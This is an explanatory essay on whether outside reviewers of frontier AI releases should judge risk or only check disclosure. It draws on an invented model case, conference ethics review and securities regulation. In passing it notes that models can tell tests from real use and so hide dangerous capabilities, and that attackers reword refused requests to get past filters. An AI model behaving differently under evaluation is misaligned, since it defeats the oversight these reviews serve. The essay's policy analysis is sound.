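# Whether Pre-Release Review of Frontier AI Should Assess Risk or Only Check Disclosure

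## What a reviewer of a frontier AI release can be asked to decide

In pre-release review of frontier AI, people outside the development team examine a new AI model, or its developer's documents about it, before the model leaves the company. These reviewers may come from a government agency, an audit firm, a research institute or a board. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, able to do tasks as different as writing code and answering medical questions, whose capability is at or near the highest available at the time. Release covers giving access to a few selected partners, selling access to customers, and publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, 2026) reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Some people who want more outside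 review think the reviewer should decide whether a release is too risky, while others think the reviewer should decide only whether the developer has stated the risks fully and truthfully.

### One release file at four levels of review

In an invented case, a developer wants to sell access to a model named Heron and sends a reviewer its risk report, a document that sets out the developer's evidence and conclusion on the risk from the model, in this case the risk of cyberattacks. The developer ran a capability test, a set of tasks that measures what a model can do. The test had 40 hacking exercises, each of which required finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and Heron completed 6. The developer also has a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. (*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare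 and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.) This developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes 20 of the 40 exercises. Although Heron's score doesn't require it, the developer has added a filter that blocks requests for attack code, and the filter stopped 97 of 100 such requests in a trial. The developer concludes that the risk of Heron giving serious help to attackers is low.

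In a **disclosure check**, the reviewer checks only whether the required statements are present. Suppose the rules call for a description of the tests, the results, the safeguards, a conclusion and the signature of a responsible officer. If the signature is missing, the reviewer sends the file back and passes it once the signature arrives. This takes an afternoon and requires no expertise in the risks being tested, such as hacking. Because the reviewer doesn't verify the statements, a file with made-up test results would also pass.

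**Verification** means finding out whether the developer's statements are true and whether it did what it said it did. The reviewer asks for the test logs, talks to the staff who ran the exercises and repeats a sample of the exercises. In Heron's case, the reviewer finds that nobody lied, but the developer tested the model without the code-running tool that customers will get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem configuration drift, in which the model stays the same while a new tool, a looser filter or a changed instruction alters what people can do with it. The developer reruns the exercises with the tool switched on, Heron completes 11, and the developer corrects the report. The conclusion stays at "low" because 11 is still under 20.

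How much a reviewer can verify depends on how definite the developer's statements are. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before it decides. It is hard to think of any conduct that would break that promise. California's frontier AI law also operates at the level of verification, at least in outline. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. But some of those claims are about how well the practices work, and checking them takes a reviewer partly into the next level.

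That level is **adequacy review**, in which the reviewer accepts the corrected numbers and asks whether they support the conclusion. Heron had one attempt at each exercise, while a real attacker can keep trying. Suppose Heron succeeds at an exercise once in 20 tries. A single attempt will most likely fail, and the developer will record a failure. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Some of the 29 exercises in the "failed" column may therefore be easy for a persistent attacker to complete with Heron. The filter result has a similar weakness, because an attacker can reword a refused request. The reviewer writes that the evidence does not support "low" and asks for a test with repeated attempts, without having to say how large the risk is.

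Homewood and colleagues use "adequacy review" more broadly, to mean asking whether a safety framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risks. Nobody can answer that without some view of how much risk is tolerable, which is already part of **risk judgment**, in which reviewers reach their own conclusion on how large the risk is and whether it is acceptable. For Heron, they would need facts that no developer could put in the file: how many criminals would use it, what they can already do with older models, how quickly hospitals and small firms repair their software, and how much Heron would help those organizations find the flaws first. Even with good estimates, two reviewers who agreed on the expected damage could disagree on whether the benefits justify it. The usual procedure in safety work, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), is to assess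 the risk, reduce it if it is unacceptable, assess again, and release the product once the risk is acceptable. The paper describes the step that combines a product's separate risks into one verdict as still underdeveloped for frontier AI.

Whether the evidence is adequate and whether the risk is acceptable are separate questions. A reviewer might find the evidence on Heron inadequate and still allow the release because attackers already have equally good tools. Or the developer might report a high risk on excellent evidence, and the reviewer might accept the whole report and object to the release because of that risk.

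None of this determines how thoroughly the reviewer checks. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade how confident an auditor can be in a finding. They range from a few weeks' work on one system to continuous checks meant to catch deliberate deception. The assurance levels are easy to confuse with levels of review, but an auditor could spend a year confirming that Heron completed 11 exercises without assessing whether 11 is a worrying number.

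### What the reviewer can do with the answer

What a reviewer can do about a finding is a separate choice from the level of review. The reviewer may have the power to advise the developer in private, to publish, to delay the release, or to forbid it. Homewood and colleagues keep the two choices apart when they discuss a company that has broken its own framework. There may be no delay, or certain actions may be delayed until the company complies in key areas, or until it complies in every area. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. It gives separate answers on what these evaluators examine, how much they publish, and whether they take a serious concern to a senior manager, the board or a government body.

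A body can judge risk without having the power to block a release. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), opposes any requirement of government permission, but wants Congress to increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, so that it can evaluate the risks of frontier models. Private graders have even less power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 10 per cent for outside vetting of its test methods, and the company was free to ignore it. An agency could also have the power to block a release without judging risk. For example, it could block Heron's release until an officer signs the report, without assessing the model's hacking risk.

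Lawmakers can also have one body judge the risk and give another the power to suspend a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has pitched a draft bill to Congress that does this, according to a Politico report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Independent evaluators would judge whether a model poses an imminent risk of certain kinds and would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. The department could then go to court, and only a federal judge could suspend the model. The threshold is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

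A reviewer's formal power does not always match its real power. A published finding that Heron is dangerous might do more to keep customers away than a veto that no official dares to use. The US government's 2026 testing scheme is hard to classify for a related reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the scheme is voluntary, but the White House has not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as de facto licensing.

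### The argument from severe and hard-to-assess harm

People worry most that frontier models will enable a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure, help an amateur obtain a biological weapon, or escape their developers' control. These harms would be very large and are very hard to estimate. Some people argue that reviewers should therefore not judge risk. This argument has two forms, which writers often treat as one.

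One argument against assessing risk is that reviewers cannot judge the risks of a frontier model. An insurer can price fire cover because thousands of houses burn every year, but no such record exists for the misuse of a model with new abilities. Carpenter (2024) names Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, as one reason drug-style licensing fits AI poorly. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, goes further and places AI among the "unknown unknowns", where people cannot even list the outcomes. It argues that if a company with full access to its own model cannot predict the model's errors, a government programme can hardly certify the model as safe.

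The other half of the "cannot" case concerns the tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one. Heron's 11 exercises prove that it can do at least those 11, but a cleverer user might get it to do 30. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. High scores are also hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a non-expert build a weapon. Righetti does take a low score as a sign of probable safety, which goes further than Barnett and Thiergart would allow. Even a perfect test of the model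 would leave out the world around it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that a model may later gain new capabilities by using other models, not yet built at the time of the review, as tools.

The other form of the argument is that reviewers *should not* judge these risks, even if they can. Its supporters give several independent reasons.

The most common objection to having a reviewer judge risk is that approval can falsely reassure people. AEI holds that a certificate gives "at most a false sense of security". For example, a hospital that sees a government approval on Heron may drop precautions it would otherwise have taken. Homewood and colleagues see the same danger in a review that only checks compliance and wrongly clears a company, so the objection is not specific to risk judgment.

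A reviewer who wrongly blocks Heron keeps it from people who would have used it to repair software, and even a correct approval takes months and costs money. AEI objects to the expense of compliance before release, and the Center for Data Innovation objects to the loss of innovation. Both objections apply mainly to a reviewer who can veto a release, and much less to one who assesses the risk but only advises.

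The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expresses the fear of arbitrary power most clearly in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026). Officials who have no fixed threshold to apply and need not publish their reasons can punish a company for its politics and claim to be acting on safety grounds. Their judgments are harder to prove wrong when the risk is hard to measure.

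The last reason is that once an agency has declared Heron's risk acceptable, the developer can shift responsibility to the agency when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe nearly the same effect as a benefit, because an independent audit can document beforehand that a company took reasonable care and may serve as evidence in court. Whether the effect is good or bad probably depends on how good the audit was.

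The objection to both forms is that someone other than the developer should judge the risks precisely because they are severe. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection against severe risks to public safety, and discussed letting regulators punish violations or license models. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval regulation, under which a developer must test before release and a regulator may refuse approval based on the results. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams, argues that liability, insurance and compensation funds all assume a company can pay for the harm afterwards, which it cannot do for a catastrophe. It concludes that telling the public about the risk is not enough, and that a public authority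 must be able to evaluate the risk and stop deployment.

Much of this case rests on a structural conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues describe, in which a developer's safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Developers do sometimes withhold models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company withheld because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But those standards were OpenAI's own, and the advisory group and board committee that may review such decisions also belong to the company.

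Supporters of outside judgment can also point out that companies already judge risk under uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Those companies had no settled probabilities and no test that could prove safety, and the danger they were judging would fall mostly on other people.

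## Ethics review in AI research and the proposed foundation models review board

AI researchers first argued over this choice in relation to their own work. In peer review, other researchers read a paper or grant proposal and advise on whether to publish or fund it, mostly by judging whether the work is sound and new. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2018) proposed that reviewers should also require authors to discuss the harm their work might do.

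### The 2018 proposal on peer review

The proposal has different rules for papers and for grants. A reviewer would reject a paper that omitted a foreseeable harm or dismissed it in a sentence. For example, if a paper on predicting illness from people's social media posts didn't mention privacy, the reviewer would reject it "for inaccurately representing the broader impacts". Once the authors had added a serious discussion of privacy, security and discrimination, they would not also have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms, though Hecht and colleagues advise doing so. Hecht and colleagues think conferences should publish a paper even if reviewers and authors agree it will do more harm than good. They would rather penalize the researcher, so that someone who keeps choosing harmful projects finds it harder to get a job, tenure or a promotion.

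For grants, they want reviewers to judge the impact itself, because taxpayers should not have to pay for research that will on balance hurt them. A proposal to automate home care for older people would have to discuss the jobs at risk, and either make a convincing case that the project does more good than harm or explain what further work would make that true. Reviewers could therefore reject a grant proposal, but not a paper, because its expected impact is bad.

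Critics replied that nobody can predict how others will use a piece of research. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) quotes Zhedong Zheng, who worked on software that tracks people across cameras. He said that bad people can always misuse new technology and that "we cannot control them".

Hecht and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two answers. The first is that authors already make predictions under uncertainty whenever they promise benefits, so they cannot use uncertainty as a reason to leave out harms. This seems right, and it also applies to a company that advertises what its new model will do for medicine. The second is that many harms are easy to foresee, as job losses from driverless cars were. This answer is less helpful for a new and severe danger. As a first threshold, Hecht and colleagues suggest that authors cover any relevant harm that has had significant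 media coverage, but a hacking ability that nobody has seen before would have had none.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, took up a similar idea in 2020. Every submission had to include a statement on the possible good and bad consequences of the work, although for very theoretical papers, authors could write that this did not apply. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* for that year, reviewers judged separately whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work and whether the paper raised ethical concerns, for instance because its main purpose was to cause injury. Reviewers who found ethical concerns flagged the paper for specialists and were not to let the flag affect their score.

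Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that NeurIPS did not reject papers solely over the impact statement. However, the conference did claim the power to reject papers over the ethics of the work. Ofer, in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers*, quotes a clause that allows this "regardless of scientific quality or contribution".

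That year the specialists saw only the flagged papers that already had strong technical reviews, 13 in all. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. The conference chairs, who were in a position to know, attributed the four rejections to ethical considerations in an account reproduced in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021). Their account conflicts with *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), which states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021. *The Ethics Board* objects that outsiders cannot tell what criteria the reviewers used, and argues that there is a fine line between rejecting a paper for misconduct and rejecting it because reviewers dislike its question or result.

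*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) analyses a sample of 300 statements, and *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, summarise this work as finding that authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations. Prunkl and colleagues mention reviewers who complained on social media about the statements' quality. The complaints were unsurprising given an earlier case they describe, in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Very few listed an environmental risk, none listed a future effect on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some later told interviewers that they had felt "out of their depth". Requiring authors to state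 risks does little if they don't know how to look for them.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors indicated where their paper discussed matters such as societal impact. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that ethics reviewers usually still had to read the whole paper to find out whether the authors had considered a problem.

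The conference began sending every flagged paper to specialists, whatever its technical merit. The chairs described the aim as educational rather than prohibitive. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and the authors met all the conditions. They rejected one paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

The chairs also reported that two specialists reading the same paper disagreed about 26 per cent of the time on whether it had an ethical issue, and about 35 per cent of the time on whether its authors had acknowledged the issue. These figures don't support the view, common among people who favour disclosure review, that checking disclosure is more objective than judging harm. The second figure is less reliable, though, because the published percentages imply that some reviewers ticked "not acknowledged"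 on papers in which neither reviewer saw an issue. The box may have confused them.

The choice of papers to flag was even less consistent. To test its reviewing in general, the conference had sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers flagged 23 papers in one set of reviews and 22 in the other, but only three papers in both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the choices were not entirely random, but a different committee would not have flagged most of the flagged papers.

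The next year, at least 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main part of the conference had no apparent ethical issue, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). In the separate track for datasets, the specialists confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four of these and left the decision to the track's chairs. Two years after the conference had rejected four papers on ethical grounds, participants were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

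NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 ethics flags among 13,321 submissions, a lower rate than in 2022, and interpreted the decline as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Because these flags are so unreliable, the decline could also mean that reviewers were flagging papers less readily.

None of these counts show whether the review changed the research. Nishi and colleagues studied this question at ICLR, another large AI conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged and that later reappeared in public after being rejected or withdrawn. In 217 of them, the authors made no visible change related to the concern, and in 153 they mainly changed the wording. In the other 76, or 17 per cent, they changed the methods or procedures, for example by removing people's identities from the data or adding a safety test. While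 reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often made concessions that they dropped after the rejection.

The 17 per cent probably understates the effect of ethics review. It leaves out accepted papers, as well as projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and if ICLR's reviewers raise as many false alarms as those at NeurIPS did, some of the unchanged papers needed no change. Even so, the 153 rewordings are a problem for the view that reviewers should check only disclosure, because many of them would count as successes by that standard even though the researchers went on doing the same thing.

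### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Researchers have usually collected their data and run their experiments by the time they submit a paper. Stanford University tried reviewing projects earlier, at the funding stage. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel of faculty members examined proposals to one of the university's AI funding programmes. The programme chose the projects it wanted to fund, then held back the money until the panel had finished.

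Applicants wrote a statement, usually about a page long, describing the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and what they would do about them. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a field close to it and one with a different perspective. Each reviewer scored their level of concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments, and the applicants saw only the comments. The panel met to discuss the proposals with the highest scores and decided which applicants had to reply. It could recommend against funding as a last resort, but the programme made the final decision.

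Scoring concern about a project is a form of risk judgment, but the panel avoided arguing about probabilities. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then explain why it was unlikely, so the organizers began requiring applicants to say how the project's design would reduce the risk. In one case, the panel worried that schools would use an AI tutor to replace teachers. Nobody could say how likely that was, but the researchers could promise to design the tutor for use with a teacher in the room, and the panel could check whether the plan included that.

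Another team wanted to build models for analysing satellite images. It acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that the project would add little risk because such governments could already gather their own data. The panel answered that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but passed the proposal without asking the team to respond.

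The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond, and it eventually supported every one. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58 per cent said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. But in interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four people could name a concrete change they had made. One medical researcher complained that the panel did not help with the hard part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

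Bernstein and colleagues ran the review they were evaluating, and point out that they had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Their results still suggest that reviewers with control over funding can judge risks without turning researchers against them. But the panel never recommended against a project, so the first year doesn't show how it would have handled one it considered too dangerous.

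### A review board for foundation models

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a board to review access to foundation models, which are general-purpose models, such as GPT-3, that people can adapt to many tasks. Their proposal, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, drew on the Stanford panel and the NeurIPS process. At the time, Meta favoured broadly open release, OpenAI let people use its models only through its own servers, and Google had published only papers about its largest models. Liang and colleagues thought it was a problem that each company decided its release policy alone, because one careless release could harm everybody and each company had to rediscover the same dangers.

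A developer would first publish a call describing the available model and the research it considers most urgent. A researcher would respond with a two- or three-page proposal stating the purpose of the work, the kind of access it needs and how the ethical and security risks would be managed. The board's chairs would send the proposal to at least three reviewers, including the developer. The reviewers would judge its scientific merit, its importance and the robustness of its ethics statement, and could ask questions or negotiate a different form of access. The chairs would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal. The developer would make the final decision, and the wider community would be told if it departed from the recommendation.

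The proposal covers only access for outside researchers and explicitly excludes products. Its reviewers would examine the plans of the researcher requesting access, whereas the reviewer in the invented Heron case examines the developer's own account of the model's risks. To judge whether a researcher's safeguards are robust, the reviewers would need some view of how dangerous the project is, so the board would be doing adequacy review and some risk judgment. Its only power over the developer would be publicity, although Liang and colleagues expected the discussion to sometimes change a developer's mind.

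They accept that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a foundation model, but they still think reviewers should judge risk. So the board would keep each decision narrow, considering one researcher with one purpose, who wants one form of access to one model at one point in time. They argue that benefits and risks are much easier to think about at that scale, and that general norms would emerge from a series of such decisions.

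This is convincing for research access. Suppose a university group asks to use Heron on the developer's servers for three months to study how often the filter against attack code fails. Reviewers can find out who the group is, and the developer can limit the number of requests, watch for misuse and cut off access. If the reviewers have misjudged the group, the damage is likely to be small.

Now suppose the developer wants to sell Heron to the public. Reviewers still know the model, the form of access and the date, but they no longer know who the users are or what they want, and the danger of misuse depends mostly on those two facts. Reviewing a thousand research projects wouldn't teach them much about either, because those applicants were all willing to describe their plans to a board.

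Part of the idea still works if the developer releases the model in stages. Liang and colleagues recommend releasing first to trusted colleagues, then to approved applicants and finally to the public, with conditions such as a waiting period and a safety standard at each step. A review body could do the same with a product and decide only whether the next few hundred customers should have it. Each decision would be easier than a decision about everyone, and the earlier customers' use would provide evidence for later decisions. This works only if the developer can withdraw the model when something goes wrong, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the weights. Somebody also still has to decide what standard the model must meet before everyone can use it. Expert boards in biology have faced a similar decision about whether to publish dangerous results.

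The foundation models review board seems to have remained a proposal. Liang and colleagues named no members and no developers that had agreed to take part, and they left the details to further discussion and experiment. Developers probably had little reason to join. Microsoft, for example, was already giving selected academic researchers access to models without such a board. A company that joined would also have had to let outsiders see each time it ignored the board's advice.

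## Securities offerings: disclosure review against merit review

An AI developer could have declined to join that board, but a company that wants to sell securities, such as shares or bonds, to the American public can't avoid review so easily. American lawmakers have tried both models. In 1911 Kansas gave an official the power to refuse offerings he thought unsound. In 1933 Congress required companies to disclose the facts and left the decision to the buyer. The two models then operated side by side for more than sixty years, so economists have been able to compare their results.

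### The Kansas law of 1911

Investors could already sue a seller for fraud, but only after the sale. Legal History Blog (2023) quotes a judge's remark that a lawsuit could "in no wise act as a preventative". Joseph Dolley, the Kansas bank commissioner, wanted to stop dishonest salesmen before they took people's savings. He persuaded the legislature to pass a law, which became known as a blue sky law because the worst shares on sale had nothing behind them except blue sky.

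Under this law, a company had to send information about itself to the commissioner, who could permit the sale only if "in his judgment" the security "promises a fair return". Another 24 states had passed blue sky laws by the end of 1913 (Mahoney and Mei, 2025, *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*). A typical law let the official inspect the company's property at the company's expense. These laws used **merit review**, in which an official decides whether an offering is fair or sound enough for the public to buy. The company had to disclose its affairs to the official but not to investors, who learned only whether he had approved the sale.

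Officials could refuse an offering without suspecting the company of fraud. *The impact of investor protection law on corporate policy and performance* (Agrawal, 2013) describes a 1924 Missouri case in which a twelve-year-old utility company wanted to sell at least $5 million of stock to buy control of a power company. The commissioner refused, judging that the power company was worth too little to justify the offering.

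It is unclear how many companies Kansas turned away. Mahoney and Mei cite an examination of the commissioner's records up to April 1913, which found 111 applications and 49 approvals. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* gives more than 700 applications and 48 approvals, while Dolley's office claimed to have investigated at least 1,400 companies and approved fewer than 100. Ress (2023), in *The Kansas Blue Sky Act of 1911*, thinks the fees the office collected point to a smaller operation than Dolley claimed. He credits the office with closing a Ponzi scheme and two dubious irrigation offerings, but Kansans still fell for a fake railroad.

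Even some supporters of the bill worried about giving one man so much power. Dolley had been a banker, and Mahoney and Mei conclude from his public statements that he thought competition from securities made banks less stable. In *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws*, Mahoney (2003) studied why 47 of the 48 states passed such laws. He found that the strength of progressive lobbies best explained whether a state passed one. The type of law depended more on how many small banks the state had, which competed with securities salesmen for people's savings. Stricter laws also raised small banks' profits. This does not prove that officials refused sound companies in order to help the banks, but a test as loose as "a fair return" would have made such favouritism hard to detect.

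### The Securities Act of 1933

The experts who drafted the federal Securities Act explicitly rejected merit review and followed a British model of public disclosure instead. Under the Act, a company files a registration statement that describes its business, finances, managers and risks, and gives buyers the main part of it as a prospectus. A company may sell a very risky investment as long as it describes the investment fully and fairly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) administers the Act. Its former chairman Jay Clayton now leads the federal AI task force.

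SEC lawyers and accountants who specialize in a company's industry may read its whole registration statement, only the financial statements, or only the parts about a particular issue, according to the agency's *Filing Review Process* (2019). They leave some registration statements unreviewed (SEC, 2015). When a company first sells shares to the public, the staff read the full registration statement and almost always comment on it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021).

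In these comments, the staff may ask the company to explain a statement, correct it or add information. The company answers by letter and amends the filing if necessary, and the staff may then send further comments. Once the company has resolved them all, it asks the SEC to declare the registration statement "effective" so that the sale can go ahead. The SEC later publishes the letters from both sides.

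Suppose a mining company writes that it expects strong production, although its accounts show no revenue. The staff might ask what this expectation is based on. If the company replies that nobody has tested the ground for ore, the staff can ask it to say so in the prospectus, but they won't stop it from selling shares.

The SEC staff's review goes beyond a disclosure check, because the staff ask whether the statements make sense and request supporting information. This involves some verification, but the staff don't, for example, drill to confirm a mining company's claims about its ore, and the SEC warns that its review doesn't guarantee a complete or accurate filing. Much of the pressure to be accurate comes from others, since outside accountants audit the financial statements and buyers can sue over important falsehoods in the registration statement. The staff also don't judge risk, in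 that they don't decide whether an investment is suitable for anyone.

The SEC staff have limited power to delay an offering. Under the Act, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing unless the company or the SEC intervenes. Companies normally include a "delaying amendment", which keeps the statement from taking effect while the staff review it. Mondaq describes a government shutdown during which companies could remove this amendment and proceed without waiting for comments. Most companies otherwise cooperate, partly because the SEC can issue a stop order against a misleading registration statement.

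Congress anticipated that sellers would present the review as an endorsement. Section 23 of the Act makes it illegal to tell a buyer that the SEC has approved a security or found its registration statement accurate. States used similar notices. An early private share offering by Apple Computer stated that California's commissioner "does not recommend or endorse the purchase of these securities". Yet *Minimum Quality Versus Disclosure Regulations* (Hilke, 1987), a Federal Trade Commission staff study, classified California among the states with the strongest quality standards. Buyers have more reason to believe such a notice from the SEC, which hasn't judged the investment, than from an official who blocks offerings he considers unsound.

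An AI law could copy section 23 and forbid developers from advertising a review as government approval. That would partly answer AEI's objection that certificates create a false sense of security, though customers might still assume that a model is safe because it passed.

### Apple's offering in Massachusetts

Apple's first public sale of shares, in December 1980, had to pass both disclosure review and merit review. It cleared the federal disclosure review, but Massachusetts officials barred its sale there as "too risky", according to *An 'Orderly' Debut For Apple* (Cole, 1980), published in the New York Times the day after the offering. Texas approved it after what its director of securities registration called "a close call". Apple didn't offer the shares in 20 states, either because of regulatory difficulties or because it expected poor sales. It didn't try to sell them in Illinois, although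 many people there were eager to buy.

Apple had earned $11.7 million in the previous financial year. But at the offering price of $22, its 54.2 million shares were worth about $1.19 billion, just over 100 times those earnings. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in R Street's *If we had it to do over again*, described the Massachusetts rules as "aimed at weeding out highfliers that don't have solid earnings foundations". According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Massachusetts refused the offering because the price was too high, which was probably the same objection.

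The officials also had in mind the recent example of Genentech, a gene-splicing company whose shares had gone on sale two months earlier at $35 and reached $86 on the first day. By Apple's debut the shares had fallen to $39, so anyone who bought at the peak had lost more than half their money. A Massachusetts official told the Journal that the state would have barred Genentech too if it had the chance again.

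R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, treats the episode as a warning to regulators who think they can predict success. Massachusetts kept its residents out of one of the most successful investments in history. But the same rule would have kept them out of expensive young companies that failed, and one case isn't enough to tell which effect was larger. The refusal did Apple little harm because it sold all five million shares elsewhere. A small company that depended on local investors might have been hurt more.

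### The evidence on merit review

Hilke tested whether merit review picked better investments. In samples of new SEC-registered shares from 1973, 1976 and 1979, he compared the shares that investors could buy in strict merit states with the whole sample. Returns on the merit-state shares varied about 11 per cent less from year to year. They were also 3.9 per cent lower on average, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. A very cautious person who owned only a few shares might have been better off with the merit-state shares.

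But the states were poor at telling good investments from bad ones. They excluded high-return shares nearly as often as low-return shares, and Hilke describes the overall pattern as close to random. The states also rarely agreed with one another, much like the two NeurIPS committees that flagged different papers. Hilke's sample left out shares sold within a single state, so we can't tell from his results how many small local frauds merit review prevented.

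Agrawal found much better results from the early blue sky laws. He followed 152 mining companies, mostly between 1910 and 1917, and compared those in states that had passed a law with those in states that had not yet passed one. After a law passed, companies increased their dividends by 6 to 13 per cent and their outstanding shares by 10 to 14 per cent, and their market valuations rose by at least 21.7 per cent. Investors seem to have been more willing to supply money once they were better protected against theft by managers.

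Michigan and West Virginia passed laws in 1913, but federal courts struck them down, and both states passed new versions in 1915. Companies there changed their behaviour only after the second laws. This makes it less likely that the companies were simply responding to a mining boom that coincided with the first laws.

Agrawal found similarly large effects in Maine, where the law prohibited fraud but had no merit review and let companies sell securities without prior permission. These results therefore don't clearly support merit review, and Agrawal concludes that the benefits came mainly from the ban on fraud.

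Mahoney and Mei argue that studies of companies with publicly traded shares miss the businesses that never got permission to raise money. They found that the capital used by a state's manufacturers grew more slowly after the state adopted a blue sky law. They also estimated 2.63 additional business failures per 1,000 businesses a year, compared with an earlier average of 8.95.

Mahoney and Mei compared Kansas with a weighted average of other states whose manufacturing had followed a similar path before 1911. By 1914, Kansas had 16 per cent less manufacturing capital per person than this average predicted. When they repeated the calculation for 21 states that had not yet passed a law, none showed as large a gap relative to the error in its earlier predictions. This is fairly good evidence of harm in Kansas, although it depends on a single measurement three years after the law. The national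 result is less secure because states without blue sky laws were already growing faster, and Mahoney and Mei had to adjust for differences in railways, schooling and coal production.

They suggest that officials refused too many companies to avoid blame. If an official approves a company that then collapses, its investors know whom to blame, but if he refuses a sound company, nobody sees the factory it would have built. An official deciding on Heron would face the same pressure.

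Some recent evidence does favor strict state laws. Mahoney and Mei cite a 2018 study by Brüggemann and colleagues, which found that small companies' shares were easier to trade in states with stricter laws. But Mahoney and Mei point out that most modern state laws also require disclosure to investors, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of merit review.

Congress ended much of the overlap with the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. States can still prosecute fraud, but they can no longer impose merit review on shares listed on the main national exchanges, so Massachusetts could not block an offering like Apple's today. Most state laws still contain merit requirements, according to the Heritage Foundation, but these now matter mainly for smaller offerings. China replaced permission with registration in early 2023, then tightened access to its stock markets again in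 2024.

### Who bears the risk

Suppose a company sells shares in a gold mine and admits that the mine may contain no gold. An investor can read this and decline. If she buys, she can lose only what she paid, and she can spread her money across many other companies. Many investors never read a prospectus, but they get some protection from professionals who do, because those professionals influence the price.

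Suppose Heron's developer publishes an accurate report stating that the model gives serious help to attackers, and then sells access to it. A customer can read the report and decline, but a criminal might use Heron to shut down a hospital that never bought access, and the patients would have had no chance to refuse the risk. The report might even attract some customers who want a model that can help with attacks.

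Bad securities can hurt outsiders too, for example when a company collapses and its workers lose their jobs. Investors usually lose money in such cases as well, so they have a reason to avoid those securities. Heron's customers, by contrast, could benefit greatly from the model while it harmed other people. The analogy with securities works better for risks to the customers themselves, such as wrong answers to medical questions.

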